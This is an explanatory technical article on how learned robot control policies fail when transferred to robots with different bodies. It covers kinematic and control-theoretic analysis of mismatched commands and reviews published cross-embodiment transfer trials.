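# How learned robot policies and self-models fail when transferred to new bodies

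## What counts as a new body for a robot policy

A robot policy is a learned program that turns what a robot senses, and usually an instruction in words, into motor commands. Engineers typically train it on recordings of people steering particular robots, then want to use it on other machines, such as a newer arm, another maker's gripper, or the same arm with its camera moved. A robot's body, which research papers call its embodiment, consists of the links, joints, motors, gripper, sensors and low-level controller that lie between the policy's output and its effect on the world. When the body changes, a policy that used to work can fail, and sometimes the robot moves dangerously.

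Suppose a policy has learned to pick up a cup with one arm, and an engineer copies it unchanged to a second arm of about the same size. With the same cup, table and instruction, the second arm moves toward the cup, stops a few centimetres short and closes its gripper on air. The policy may have located the cup correctly, but its commands are the ones that would have brought the first arm there.

In *SPACE* (2026), Lee, Jeon and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations from a UR5, a common industrial arm, and ran it on a Franka Research 3, an arm popular in laboratories. The task was to sweep a cloth across a table. The Franka reached too short and never succeeded. When they retrained the policy to predict movements instead of commands, and added a small program to work out the commands the Franka needed, it succeeded in 92% of trials. So the original demonstrations contained enough information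 about how to sweep the cloth. In the other direction, *Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation* (2025) reports that policies trained on a Franka could not run on a UR5e because of frequent safety violations.

### Policies, action spaces and self-models

*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) writes a policy as a probability distribution, π(a<sub>t:t+H</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, c). It assigns probabilities to possible sequences of upcoming actions, given the history h<sub>t</sub> of observations and actions and a context c, such as an instruction. No term in the formula describes the robot's body unless c includes a description of it, and in many policies it doesn't. According to *H-Zero* (2025), a paper on walking humanoids, this is because developers usually train a controller for one robot, whose physical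 properties never vary during training, so the controller comes to rely on them without representing them.

A robot foundation model is a large policy trained on many tasks, and usually many robots, so that others can reuse it. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a model pretrained on images and text. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante et al., 2026) adopts a definition in which a VLA must take camera images and language as inputs and directly generate control commands. Pretraining on images and text teaches the model a lot about objects such as cups, but very little about how far a particular arm moves in response to a numerical command.

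The action space is the set of commands a policy may issue, with their units, reference frame and rate. Lee and colleagues describe four common ones, which differ in whether a command addresses the joints or the end effector (the gripper, hand or tool at the end of the arm) and whether it gives an absolute target or a change from the current position. "Turn the elbow to 40 degrees" puts the gripper in different places on arms of different proportions, while "Move the gripper two centimetres forward" describes a movement that most arms could attempt. Joint commands therefore tie a policy closely to one arm's kinematics, the relation between joint angles and positions in space. Joint and end-effector commands both leave the policy sensitive to differences in dynamics, the relation between forces and motion.

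A self-model is a robot's model of its own body. It predicts where the robot's parts are and how they will move in response to a given motor command, whereas a policy maps observations to commands. Engineers can write a self-model from the design drawings, or the robot can learn one from its own movements. The difference between the self-model's prediction and the subsequent sensor readings is called the prediction residual. Like a policy, a self-model can become outdated when the body changes, and it may keep predicting the old body's movements.

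### From camera image to motor current

Every stage of a control cycle depends on the robot's body. The figures below come from *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence runs on several kinds of robot.

1. Cameras take images, and encoders in the joints measure their angles. π0.7 receives up to four views, including one from each wrist, along with the joint angles. The body determines where the cameras sit, how many angles there are and what each one means. It also appears in the picture. Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, point out that the gripper fills a large and consistent part of every wrist-camera frame, so a policy grows accustomed to its look.

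2. The network computes an action chunk, a run of 50 future commands. Here it is the old bodies that matter, because the commands resemble those that worked on the robots in the training data.

3. Software plays out the first 15 or 25 commands at the robot's control rate and then switches to a fresh chunk. The UR5e arms in these experiments take 20 commands a second and the other robots 50, so a full chunk spans two and a half seconds on the UR5e and one second elsewhere.

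4. If the commands specify gripper poses, a calculation called inverse kinematics finds joint angles that produce them. It depends on link lengths, joint limits and the position of the base, and for a pose out of reach it has no exact solution. If the policy commands joint angles directly, this step drops out, and the policy has to have learned the geometry itself.

5. A low-level controller compares each target angle with the measured one. π0.7's robots use a simple design, the PD controller, which calls for a torque proportional to the gap minus a damping term proportional to the joint's speed. The two constants of proportion are its gains. Electronics then drive enough current through the motor to produce that torque. Gearing, friction, motor strength and the weight of the arm and its load determine how far the joint gets before the next command arrives.

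6. The fingers meet the cup or miss it, and their shape and surface help decide whether the grip holds. New images arrive and the cycle restarts.

That last step may let the policy correct small errors if its training data included similar ones, but it is much less help to an engineer diagnosing a failure. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) discusses a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may be stale, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late, and an engineer cannot tell which from the miss alone.

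### How bodies differ

Differences between bodies fall roughly into six groups, and a change of robot usually brings several at once.

- Link lengths and joint count. These set what an arm can reach and how it must fold to get there. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), one grasping policy ran on several arms and did worst on the UR3e, which has a particularly short forward reach.
- Mass and motor strength, along with inertia, stiffness and damping. Ai and colleagues found their heavy UR5e arms harder for people to steer, and less suited to very precise grasps, than the light arms that supplied most of their laundry data.
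- Gripper shape. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, note that "lift the cup" stays the same goal when the number of fingers changes, while the grasp and the pattern of contact may have to change.
- Camera position. According to Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, moving the wrist camera or altering the gripper is often enough to stop a leading VLA from working without further training.
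- Control rate and controller gains, which can differ between two otherwise identical arms.
- Command format: joints or gripper poses, absolute or relative, and measured from which origin along which axes. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) moved a simulated task from a UR5 to a Fanuc arm while also shifting the base and rotating the gripper's coordinate axes. Policies with the other action spaces in the comparison failed completely until they received data from the new arm.

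Some differences between robot bodies are only differences in convention. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, observe that robot description files can assign different axes to physically equivalent joints, so the same number may represent different rotations. They also point out that physically different arms can produce inputs in the same format. The Piper and Piper-X arms in their tests have different kinematic structures but the same sensors and the same number of joint readings, so the input format doesn't indicate which arm a policy is controlling.

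A robot can also become a new body for a policy when its hardware or load changes. Joints wear, a collision bends a link, or a technician replaces the hand. A tool moves the point of contact outwards, and a heavy object in the gripper makes the arm respond less to the same command. Even two robots with the same model number can be different bodies for a policy. Lee and colleagues tested a policy on two units of the same Franka model with the same controller software. The policy moved a box onto a desk in 98% of trials on the unit that had supplied its training data and in 18% on the other. They attribute the drop to wear, manufacturing differences and details such as cable tension, though the experiment does not separate these causes.

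Many changes can break a policy even when the robot's body stays the same. Domae and colleagues count only problems that arise in getting something reusable to run on a different body, so they exclude new lighting, unfamiliar objects and new procedures on the same robot. This distinction matters because when a robot with a new gripper fails in a new kitchen, the kitchen may be the cause.

### Four degrees of novelty

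Published tests of transfer differ a great deal in how new the body is. Four degrees cover them:

- A new task on a known body. The training data include this robot, but show the task only on other robots or in video of people.
- A new pairing of known parts. The parts closest to the task, usually the gripper and its camera, match the training data, but a different arm carries them.
- An unseen body of a familiar type. No training data come from this robot, though it shares a general plan with the training robots, such as a single arm ending in a two-jaw gripper.
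- A body of another type. The plan itself differs, as when a five-fingered hand replaces a gripper.

*Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) defines a new task on a known body exactly. If O is the set of robot–task pairs in any stage of training and H is the set of test pairs, then H ∩ O = ∅, but every robot and every task in H also appears in O as part of another pair. The Piper-X test of Lin and colleagues fits this definition, with five tasks that had been demonstrated only on the Piper. So does the best-known result of Ai and colleagues, in which two UR5e arms folded shirts although all the folding data came from other robots. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) likewise uses the term cross-embodiment transfer when a familiar robot learns new tasks from video of another robot or of people. These results are useful for a company with many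 robots, but they are not evidence of how a policy would perform on a robot it has never controlled.

The sharpest dispute over terms concerns new pairings. *RDT2* (2026) describes its tests on Franka and UR5e arms as tests on an "unseen embodiment". Its training data came from handheld grippers, so in one sense the arms were entirely new. Zha and colleagues object that the new robots had to share the gripper design and wrist-camera arrangement of the training data. Piseno and colleagues add that the gripper therefore looks essentially the same in the wrist view as it did in training. The objection is fair about the images, but the arms' reach and response did change, and each arm's inverse kinematics and controllers had to compensate.

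Zha and colleagues tested their policy on unseen bodies of a familiar type: a YAM arm, a Kinova arm and a Franka with a new gripper and wrist camera. The Franka is a borderline case, since the training data included Franka arms. Piseno and colleagues criticise this test too, because the grippers all had two jaws and the same colour. Their own tests include a different type of body, a five-fingered hand controlled by a policy whose final training used data from a single two-jaw gripper. But the hand used its thumb and middle finger as the two jaws, and Piseno and colleagues don't claim any skills that require a hand rather than a gripper. *CEI* (2026) also connects grippers with dexterous hands, by converting demonstrations from one to the other.

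Papers apply "zero-shot cross-embodiment transfer", or a close variant, to all four degrees. "Zero-shot" means only that the policy had no training data from the new body, or none for the new task on that body. What such a claim means therefore depends on which factor researchers held out of training (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026). Transfer to a held-out body, one excluded from training to test transfer, is much harder than transfer to a held-out robot–task pair. Zero-shot transfer can also still require setup. Piseno and colleagues need the new gripper's geometry and the camera's position, and *Contact-Anchored Policies* required a new gripper mount and new inverse kinematics for each arm. With large training datasets, it is also hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge.

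### From pooled data to general models

The modern line of work began with *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded runs on 22 types of robot. Two existing policies, RT-1 and RT-2, were then retrained on data from nine of the robot arms. Pooling helped most where data were scarce. The smaller network, RT-1-X, beat the original laboratories' methods on four of five small datasets, but on large datasets it did worse than the same network trained on one robot's data alone. Only the larger model, RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, made up the loss. None of these tests used a new robot. By late 2026 policies were being trained on far more bodies, with *OmniAct* (2026) using some 800,000 computer-generated ones. General-purpose models had also begun to control arms themselves. *Systematically Exploring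 the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model completed 49 of 50 trials with a Franka arm on the RoboLab benchmark, against 18 for π0.5, a specialised vision-language-action model. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026), a model trained only on two-armed YAM robots controlled a simulated single-arm Franka, which had one more joint per arm, a different gripper and different cameras. The model issued only gripper poses, and separate software converted them into joint commands for the Franka.

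## How the same command produces a different motion

In that last test, the software that converted gripper poces into joint commands used the correct geometry for the Franka. A policy that commands joints directly has no such converter, and a converter, where there is one, may have a wrong angle, length or unit. In either case, the same command moves the new robot differently from the robots in the training data. Kinematics and control theory predict much of what happens next, without any experiment.

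The main tool is the Jacobian, J, a table of numbers that relates small turns of the joints to the resulting gripper movement. If a shoulder joint turns by one degree and the gripper is 60 cm away, the gripper moves about a centimetre, at right angles to the line between them. At twice the distance, it moves about two. The Jacobian depends on the link lengths and the arm's posture, so each body has its own. The inverse, J⁻¹, gives the joint turns that produce a desired gripper movement.

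Let Ĵ be the assumed Jacobian, the one for which the commands would be correct. A hand-written controller has Ĵ in its code. A learned policy usually contains no such matrix, but it was trained on commands that suited the training arm, so it behaves roughly as if Ĵ were that arm's Jacobian.

### One correction at a time

Suppose a policy corrects its error by sight. After k corrections the gripper is displaced from the target by e(k), and the next command should remove a fraction λ of that displacement. Control engineers call λ the gain. One correction then works like this:

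1. The intended gripper movement is −λe(k).
2. On the assumed body, a joint movement of −λĴ⁻¹e(k) would produce it.
3. The real body turns that joint movement into a gripper movement of −λJĴ⁻¹e(k).
4. Adding this to the old displacement gives the new one:

e(k+1) = (I − λJĴ⁻¹)e(k)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the assumed Jacobian is right, JĴ⁻¹ equals I and each correction shrinks the error to 1 − λ times its previous size. Otherwise, JĴ⁻¹ describes how the new body distorts an intended movement.

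Engineers have studied this problem for decades as visual servoing, the steering of a robot by camera. Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), in *Visual Servoing*, derive a version in which the controller corrects continuously, and the error is sure to shrink if the actual movement always has some component in the intended direction. A policy that corrects in separate steps must also keep its gain low enough not to overshoot badly before the next image arrives.

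### A rotated frame, a wrong scale and a longer forearm

Take a new robot whose controller measures horizontal directions from axes rotated by an angle θ. Every intended movement comes out rotated by θ, and each correction multiplies the length of the error by √(1 − 2λcosθ + λ²). That factor is below 1 only if λ is below 2cosθ. For a gain of 0.5 it gives:

| Rotation of the axes | Factor applied to the error by each correction | Corrections needed to get from 10 cm to 1 mm |
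|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 7 |
| 30° | 0.62 | 10 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 33 |
| 75° | 0.996 | 1,040 |
| 100° | 1.19 | never |

At 30° the gripper curves in towards the target, but at 100° it spirals outwards. Beyond 90°, every command moves the gripper partly away from the target, so a lower gain would only slow the spiral.

Suppose the axes are right but the new robot moves 2.5 times as far as intended. With a gain of 0.9, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − 0.9 × 2.5 = −1.25. The error changes sign and grows by 25%, so a gripper that starts 10 cm to the right of the cup goes to 12.5 cm on the left, then 15.6 cm on the right. With a gain of 0.5, the factor would be −0.25, and the gripper would settle after a few swings. Undershooting is much less of a problem. If the robot moves half as far as intended, the factor at a gain of 0.9 is 0.55, and the gripper approaches the cup more slowly.

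A difference in link length matters most when the robot doesn't use vision to correct its motion. Suppose the policy commands joint angles that suited the training arm, but the new arm's forearm is 5 cm longer. Every joint reaches its commanded angle, so the joint encoders show no error, but the gripper ends up 5 cm too far along the direction of the forearm.

With visual correction, the same error in forearm length hardly matters. For an arm with two joints moving in a plane, JĴ⁻¹ leaves one component of an intended movement unchanged and multiplies the other by the ratio of the real forearm length to the assumed one. For a real length of 40 cm and an assumed length of 35 cm, that ratio is 1.14. At a gain of 0.5, each correction reduces the two components of the error to 0.50 and 0.43 of their previous size, so the 5 cm miss falls below a millimetre after about six corrections.

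### Why moderate errors go unnoticed

A robot with its axes 30° off still reaches the cup, a little late and along a slightly curved path. It needs ten corrections instead of seven, which will hardly affect its success rate, so reaching targets is weak evidence that a robot's frames and scales are right. The number of corrections rises quickly near the threshold for instability. It increases about thirtyfold between 60° and 75°, and just beyond 75° the motion becomes unstable.

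In *Convergence of Hybrid Visual Servoing as a Gradient Flow*, Abdul Hafez (2026) calculated how much error one well-designed controller tolerates when the camera is mounted on an arm. The controller is guaranteed to converge if the difference between the actual and ideal movements stays smaller than the ideal movement, on a suitable measure of size. An error that only scales the movement meets this condition for any factor between 0 and 2. Abdul Hafez then added realistic calibration errors of 3% in focal length, 5 pixels in the image centre, and 1° and 5 mm in the mounting of the camera. In one test geometry, the difference was at most 0.26 times the ideal movement. This rose to 0.39 with errors twice as large, 0.66 at four times and 1.03 at six times, so the condition held up to about five times the original errors. These figures come from sampled positions and are not a proof, but they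 are consistent with the advice of Chaumette and colleagues that a coarse estimate of where the camera sits on the arm is good enough.

The margin can also change during a single reach. *Dynamic effects in high-performance visual servoing* (Corke and Good, 1992) lists delay, vibration, and a gain that varies with perspective as the three main dynamic effects in fast camera-guided motion. As a camera on the gripper nears an object, the same movement shifts the object further across the image. A controller that works on distances in the image without accounting for this may approach smoothly and then oscillate just before the grasp.

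### Where wrong scales and directions come from

A factor of 2.5 may sound like a blunder that nobody would make, but a few lines of preprocessing can produce it. Many policies do not output centimetres or degrees. During training, software rescales each component of a command to a range of about −1 to 1, and at run time it converts the network's output back. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, give a common formula, which apart from a tiny constant to prevent division by zero is

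ã = 2(a − q₀₁)/(q₉₉ − q₀₁) − 1

Here a is the physical command, ã is its rescaled value, and q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the normalisation statistics, which are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that component in the training data. An output of 0.5 can't be converted to a physical command without them.

Suppose the old robot's commands ranged over ±2 cm both forwards and sideways. A policy output of 0.5 on each axis then means 1 cm forward and 1 cm left. If an engineer decodes that output with statistics from a new robot, whose commands ranged over ±5 cm forwards and ±2 cm sideways, the gripper moves 2.5 cm forward and 1 cm left, which is too far and 23° off course.

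Ranges that are not centred on zero can reverse a movement. If vertical commands ranged from −1 to 3 cm on the old robot, a rise of half a centimetre is normalised to −0.25. A new robot with a range of −2 to 2 cm would decode that as a descent of half a centimetre. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this reversal, from the statistics of two public datasets, Bridge and Berkeley UR5. With the ranges above, the command to stay still would also become a descent of 1 cm. At a gain of 0.5, visual correction would cancel this constant descent only once the gripper was 2 cm below its target.

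Keeping the old statistics avoids these distortions if the commands are in true physical units. Zha and colleagues do this, using one set of percentiles from their whole training set for every unseen arm. But the old statistics only reproduce the numbers sent to the old robot, so if its controller converted a command of 1 to 2 cm and the new controller converts it to 5 cm, every movement will be 2.5 times too large. With joint commands, keeping the statistics preserves the angles, but the new arm's link lengths still change where the gripper goes.

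Mismatched normalisation statistics can make a policy fail even when the robot's body stays the same. Hong and colleagues trained a policy on a series of tasks with a single two-armed robot and compared five ways of normalising its commands. Using different statistics in training and at run time was one of the practices that led to severe failures.

A difference in command rate can also act as a scale error. If commands are speeds, a robot that takes 50 commands a second holds each one for 20 milliseconds, while a robot that takes 20 a second holds each one for 50 milliseconds and travels 2.5 times as far. If commands are displacements, the distance per command stays the same, but replaying them at 50 a second when they were recorded at 20 a second requires 2.5 times the speed. A heavy arm may lag behind its commands at that speed.

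### Acting on old images

The derivation so far assumes that each command rests on a current image. If the image is d corrections old and the robot has kept moving in the meantime, the equation becomes

e(k+1) = e(k) − λJĴ⁻¹e(k−d)

With the right geometry, delayed correction is stable only if the gain λ is below 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)), where d is the delay measured in corrections. This limit is 1.00 for a delay of one correction, 0.62 for two and 0.45 for three. *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) contains the same bound, since harvesting based on old population counts leads to similar mathematics.

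Solving the equation with both delay and rotation gives a gain limit of 2sin((90° − θ)/(2d+1)), where θ is the rotation and d is the delay in corrections. At a gain of 0.5, a robot remains stable if its axes are 30° off or its images are two corrections old. With both, the limit drops to 0.42 and the motion becomes unstable. A delay that was harmless on the old robot can therefore make the motion unstable on a new one whose axes are rotated.

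Lowering the gain restores stability, but Chaumette and colleagues show that the gripper then trails a moving target by a distance inversely proportional to the gain. The other option is to halt the robot while the network computes. In a still scene, nothing then moves between image and command, and the only drawback is lost time.

Action chunks make the delay easy to overlook. *vla.simd* (2026), on running policies on ordinary processors, distinguishes the rate at which a robot receives commands from the rate at which it gets visual feedback. An arm that executes 25 commands from each chunk gets a new plan every half second at 50 commands a second, but only every 1.25 seconds at 20. Between plans it moves without new visual feedback, like the arm with the longer forearm. *VLASH* (2025) describes a further mismatch when the robot switches chunks while moving. The network computed the new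 commands for the robot's position when the image was taken, but the robot starts them from a different position, which makes its motion jerky and unstable.

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay in simulation, without changing the body. The targets moved at 10 cm a second, so a delay of 100 milliseconds put a target one centimetre away from where the image showed it. Success fell from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Old images did the most harm in tasks that need precise placement, and pauses did the most harm in tasks that need continuous motion. In *DynamicVLA* (2026), a policy trained on moving objects, extra delay made little difference until the robot began to run out of commands before the next chunk arrived. Success then dropped, so a test with only a little extra delay would not reveal this threshold either.

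### Errors that visual correction cannot repair

Feedback drives the measured error to zero, so if the measurement is biased, the robot settles in the wrong place, however good its Jacobian is. Chaumette and colleagues note that a badly calibrated camera has this effect when the controller estimates positions from the image. Their remedy is to record the goal image with the same camera, at the correct final position, so that the bias cancels. A policy's training images do something similar for the training robot. On a new body with a shifted camera or longer fingers, the training image of a gripper correctly placed around a cup corresponds to a different position, so the bias no longer cancels.

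Some targets are out of reach. Abdul Hafez simulated a seven-joint arm with a controller whose convergence theory covers the camera's position but not the arm's joints. Of 2,600 runs, 2,438 converged and the other 162 ended at a joint limit. Problems can also begin before an arm reaches a limit. When an arm is nearly straight, its Jacobian is close to singular, so joint movements barely push the gripper further out, and inverting the Jacobian produces very large joint speeds. *Visual Servoing with Geometrically Interpretable Neural Perception* (2022) warns that such positions disrupt convergence. A shorter arm straightens sooner, so it may be nearly straight at a target the old arm reached easily.

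Once a gripper touches a surface, the force it applies matters more than its position, and the same position command can produce different forces on different arms. Suppose a command places the gripper one centimetre below a table top. The table stops it, and the controller pushes in proportion to the remaining gap. An arm that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre presses with 5 newtons, and one with a stiffness of 3,000 presses with 30. The camera image may be the same in both cases. Domae and colleagues argue more generally that the same gripper displacement can have different physical effects, because a different gripper or mobile base changes how the robot makes contact and recovers from errors.

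Even when the gripper follows exactly the right path, the rest of the arm may not. A gripper's position and orientation take six numbers to specify, so an arm with seven joints has one degree of freedom left over. Its elbow can swing around the line from shoulder to wrist while the gripper stays still. If the upper arm and forearm are each 40 cm long and the wrist is 60 cm from the shoulder, the elbow travels on a circle with a radius of 26 cm, so it can move by more than half a metre while e(k) remains zero. A policy that commands only gripper poses leaves the elbow's position to the inverse kinematics, which may place the elbow differently on each arm, and it could hit people or objects beside the robot.

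### Where a learned policy departs from the equation

The geometric results hold for any policy. Training cannot make an arm reach beyond its length, and a correct gripper path does not determine where the elbow of a seven-joint arm goes. The stability thresholds are less general because they assume a linear controller with a fixed gain. A learned policy has no fixed gain, so it may move fast at a distance, slow down near the cup, and behave differently again when the image is unfamiliar. If it plans a whole reach in one chunk, it resembles a controller with a gain near 1, which stays stable for rotations below 60° and scale factors below 2. An error also cannot grow by 25% a step for long, because the arm soon meets a speed limit, a joint limit or an obstacle.

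A policy can also fail where the equation predicts no trouble. Wen and colleagues found that DynamicVLA kept oscillating in front of stationary objects as if it were intercepting fast ones. The policy caused this oscillation, not a mismatched Jacobian. Commands in gripper coordinates should remove most of the kinematic mismatch between arms, yet Zha and colleagues report that existing policies that use them still rarely work on new robots.

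A condition that guarantees convergence can also be far stricter than necessary. Across the geometries and settings examined, Abdul Hafez's computer-assisted proofs guaranteed convergence for only about 2% to 19% of a set of random starting positions. In simulation, about 99% of the full set converged.

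## Trials on real robots

A learned policy reacts to things that aren't in any Jacobian, such as how the gripper looks in the wrist camera, so engineers can't predict by calculation alone how it will behave on a new robot. They can find out by running trials, at least for the robots and tasks tested.

Zha and colleagues ran one of the more demanding tests, on three single-arm robots. These count as unseen bodies of a familiar type, though there is some doubt about the Franka. Their own policy, LAP-3B, completed 52% of its trials on these arms. The five released vision-language-action models they tested completed none, although one worked well on the robot it had been tuned for.

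### Teaching a policy with phrases

LAP-3B has two parts. The larger is a model pretrained on images and text, with about three billion parameters. The smaller, called the action expert, draws on the larger part's internal activity to compute numerical gripper commands. Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 has the same layout. The two differ in what the larger part practises during training. In most VLAs it learns to predict commands coded as digits or arbitrary symbols, for which ordinary text is poor preparation. LAP-3B's larger part predicts phrases, which a program writes from the recorded movements:

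1. The program takes a short run of recorded gripper movement and adds up the total displacement and rotation.
2. It rounds the totals to whole numbers and fills in a template, which gives a phrase such as "move forward 3 cm, tilt forward 30 degrees".
3. For half of the examples it measures directions from the robot's base, and for the other half from the gripper. The prompt names the frame.
4. The larger part learns to produce the phrase from the camera images, the instruction and the gripper's current pose.
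5. The action expert learns the numerical commands at the same time, but its errors do not adjust the larger part, which therefore learns from words alone.

On the robot, the action expert works without generated phrases, and the policy runs at 25 Hz. The phrases affect only what the network learns.

To isolate their effect, Zha and colleagues trained three more policies with the same architecture and data mixture. One used the compressed symbols of π0.5, one gave its larger part no commands to predict, and one, a copy of VLA-0, wrote commands as strings of digits. Each robot then attempted two of five tasks, 20 times each: putting an object in a container, sorting everything on the table into a basket, pulling a tissue from its box, moving a towel into a basket, and pouring from a bowl. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task.

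On the new arms, LAP-3B succeeded about twice as often as the best of these matched policies, a lead of roughly 30 percentage points. This is good evidence that the phrases help. But the best matched policy succeeded in roughly a quarter of its trials without phrases, so the phrases cannot account for the whole gap between 52% and zero.

The researchers also tested every policy on a robot from the training data, the DROID setup, which is a Franka arm with a Robotiq gripper and shares its name with a large public dataset. Nearly all the released models failed there too, so their zero scores on the new arms may have little to do with the change of body. The results for π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 tuned on that dataset, are more informative about the effect of a new body. It did about as well as LAP-3B on the DROID robot but failed every trial on the other three.

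The VLA-0 copy failed differently, barely moving on the DROID robot. Zha and colleagues found that it had learned to predict only very small commands, which they attributed to overfitting on large, noisy data. Because this happened on a known robot, it was a failure of training, not transfer. Success rates reveal little about how a policy fails, since an arm that barely moves and an arm that strikes the table both score zero.

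The paper's hypothesis is that phrases help on a new arm because they preserve what the pretrained model already knows about objects and directions, while training on arbitrary symbols overwrites some of it. Another result fits this hypothesis: success rose on both the YAM and the new Franka setup when the researchers also had the model describe how the robot had moved between two images. LAP-3B also made smaller errors on recorded data from unseen robots, though that is weaker evidence.

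Harder tasks still required data from the new robot. With 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a rack, LAP-3B scored about half of the available points on the YAM arm. The matched policies needed about 2.5 times as many demonstrations to reach that score.

### What the look of the gripper costs

Piseno and colleagues later tested LAP-3B and a DROID-tuned π0.5 on other new bodies, and their results look very different. π0.5 performed reasonably well, and LAP-3B had no clear lead over it.

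Part of the explanation is a conversion step between the policy and the robot. The π0.5 policy used in the trials outputs joint angles for the Franka arm in its training data. For each command, software calculates where the two tips of the old gripper would have gone, then solves for the joint angles that bring two tips of the new gripper or hand to the same place. A reverse calculation converts the new robot's joint angles into those the old robot would have had, which the policy receives as input. Without such a conversion, a policy that outputs seven joint angles has no obvious way to command a YAM arm, which has six joints.

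The other component is their own method, Cloak, which hides the gripper from the policy. Software poses a 3D model of the gripper using the joint readings and projects it into the wrist camera's image. The network receives the image as a grid of 256 patches and ignores every patch that the gripper mostly covers. During training, the software also adds random bumps and holes to the hidden region so that the policy doesn't rely on one outline.

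| Body | π0.5 with conversion | LAP-3B | Cloak with conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gripper on a Franka (no conversion needed) | 89.3% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| New two-jaw gripper on the same arm | 69.0% | 60.9% | 85.1% |
| YAM arm and gripper | 69.5% | 68.5% | 86.3% |
| Five-fingered hand on the same arm as the original | 54.4% | 60.2% | 81.8% |

Each figure averages 48 trials, 12 on each of four tasks, with the same objects, positions and instructions for every policy. The score measures progress through the steps of a task, so a robot that grasps an object and then drops it gets partial credit. This makes the scores higher than success rates would be. However, π0.5 averaged 95.8% on pick-and-place with the new gripper, which required finishing most of those trials, so partial credit doesn't fully explain its high scores. The conversion is a more likely reason that π0.5 did so much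 better here than in the trials of Zha and colleagues, although the robots and the details of tuning also differed.

Cloak and π0.5 used the same conversion, so comparing them isolates the effect of hiding the gripper. Hiding it raised the score by 16 points with the new gripper, 17 on the YAM and 27 with the hand, with standard errors of about four points. The random changes to the outline mattered most for the hand, where the score without them was 65.1%. Removing the wrist camera was not a good substitute for hiding the gripper, since a version of π0.5 with only the external camera scored 36.5% even on its original gripper.

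Piseno and colleagues conclude that appearance is the main obstacle to this kind of transfer. Their data support this for robots whose software already handles the geometry, and for tasks that two fingertips can do. They also made transfer to the hand easier by designing its camera mount so that the fingers would appear roughly where the old gripper had been. π0.5 had learned from many robots before its final training on a single gripper, so a policy trained on only one robot might not do as well.

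### Changing the arm and keeping the gripper

If an unfamiliar gripper in the wrist view hurts performance so much, a robot that keeps its gripper and camera should tolerate a new arm quite well. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a swap in *VLMs are Native Action Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.8-27B, a general model for images and text, on 30 demonstrations per task from a UR3, a small industrial arm with six joints. They then moved the same model to a Flexiv arm with seven.

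The model writes each command as a line of text that gives a direction and distance, an axis and angle of rotation, and a gripper opening. To make those numbers meaningful, software draws the gripper's coordinate axes on the wrist image and provides the distance to the nearest surface ahead, as measured by a depth camera. Each arm uses its own inverse kinematics to carry out the commands, and the robot takes new images after each one.

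Each arm attempted six tasks 30 times each, including folding a T-shirt, opening a laptop, hanging a cup on a peg and putting a cube in a drawer. The UR3 succeeded in 115 of 180 trials (63.9%) and the Flexiv in 112 (62.2%). On each task, the two arms' success counts differed by at most one.

This is a new pairing of known parts, and it favours transfer because both arms carried the same model of gripper and started from matching gripper poses. The researchers also dropped the external camera for this experiment, so the policy received no outside view of an unfamiliar arm. Based on the geometry, little should change under those conditions. Yi and colleagues ran no other policy on the Flexiv, so the trial doesn't show which part of their design was necessary.

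A separate experiment in the same paper tested Qwen-3.8-27B before any tuning. The model had never learned robot commands, so it had no behavior from another body to carry over. It completed 79.4% of trials on six easier UR3 tasks, such as picking up a block or closing a drawer, while π0.5 needed 30 demonstrations per task to reach 76.1%. Removing either the drawn axes or the distance measurement reduced Qwen's success rate to zero. This suggests that a policy can work without data from a robot if it is given the meaning of its commands on that robot. That information has to come from a calibrated camera and a correct description of the arm.

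*RDT2* applies the idea of a constant gripper on a much larger scale. People recorded more than 10,000 hours of household tasks with about 100 handheld grippers. The team rebuilt the handheld device with stiffer material and infrared tracking because the policy would have learned small inconsistencies in the recorded poses. The paper makes a matching gripper and camera a condition of transfer. A company that can choose its gripper may find this condition easy to meet, but the result offers little reassurance to one that wants to run a policy on a robot it already owns, given how much π0.5's performance dropped when only the gripper changed.

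### A known robot and a new task

The shirt-folding trials of Ai and colleagues, by contrast, tested a new task on a known body. Their model, π0.7, had learned folding from other robots, mostly light two-armed ones, but it had also learned from two-armed UR5e robots doing other work, such as packing a bag into a backpack. It therefore already had examples of what its commands do on a UR5e and of how that robot's grippers look, the two things that caused trouble in the trials above.

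The test was still difficult because the UR5e arms are longer and much heavier than the light ones, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. π0.7 folded the shirt in 80% of trials and earned 85.6% of the available points. For comparison, ten people who steer robots for the company attempted the same task. They had an average of 375 hours' experience and ranked in the top 2% of its operators, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practice. They succeeded in 80.6% of trials and earned 90.9% of the points.

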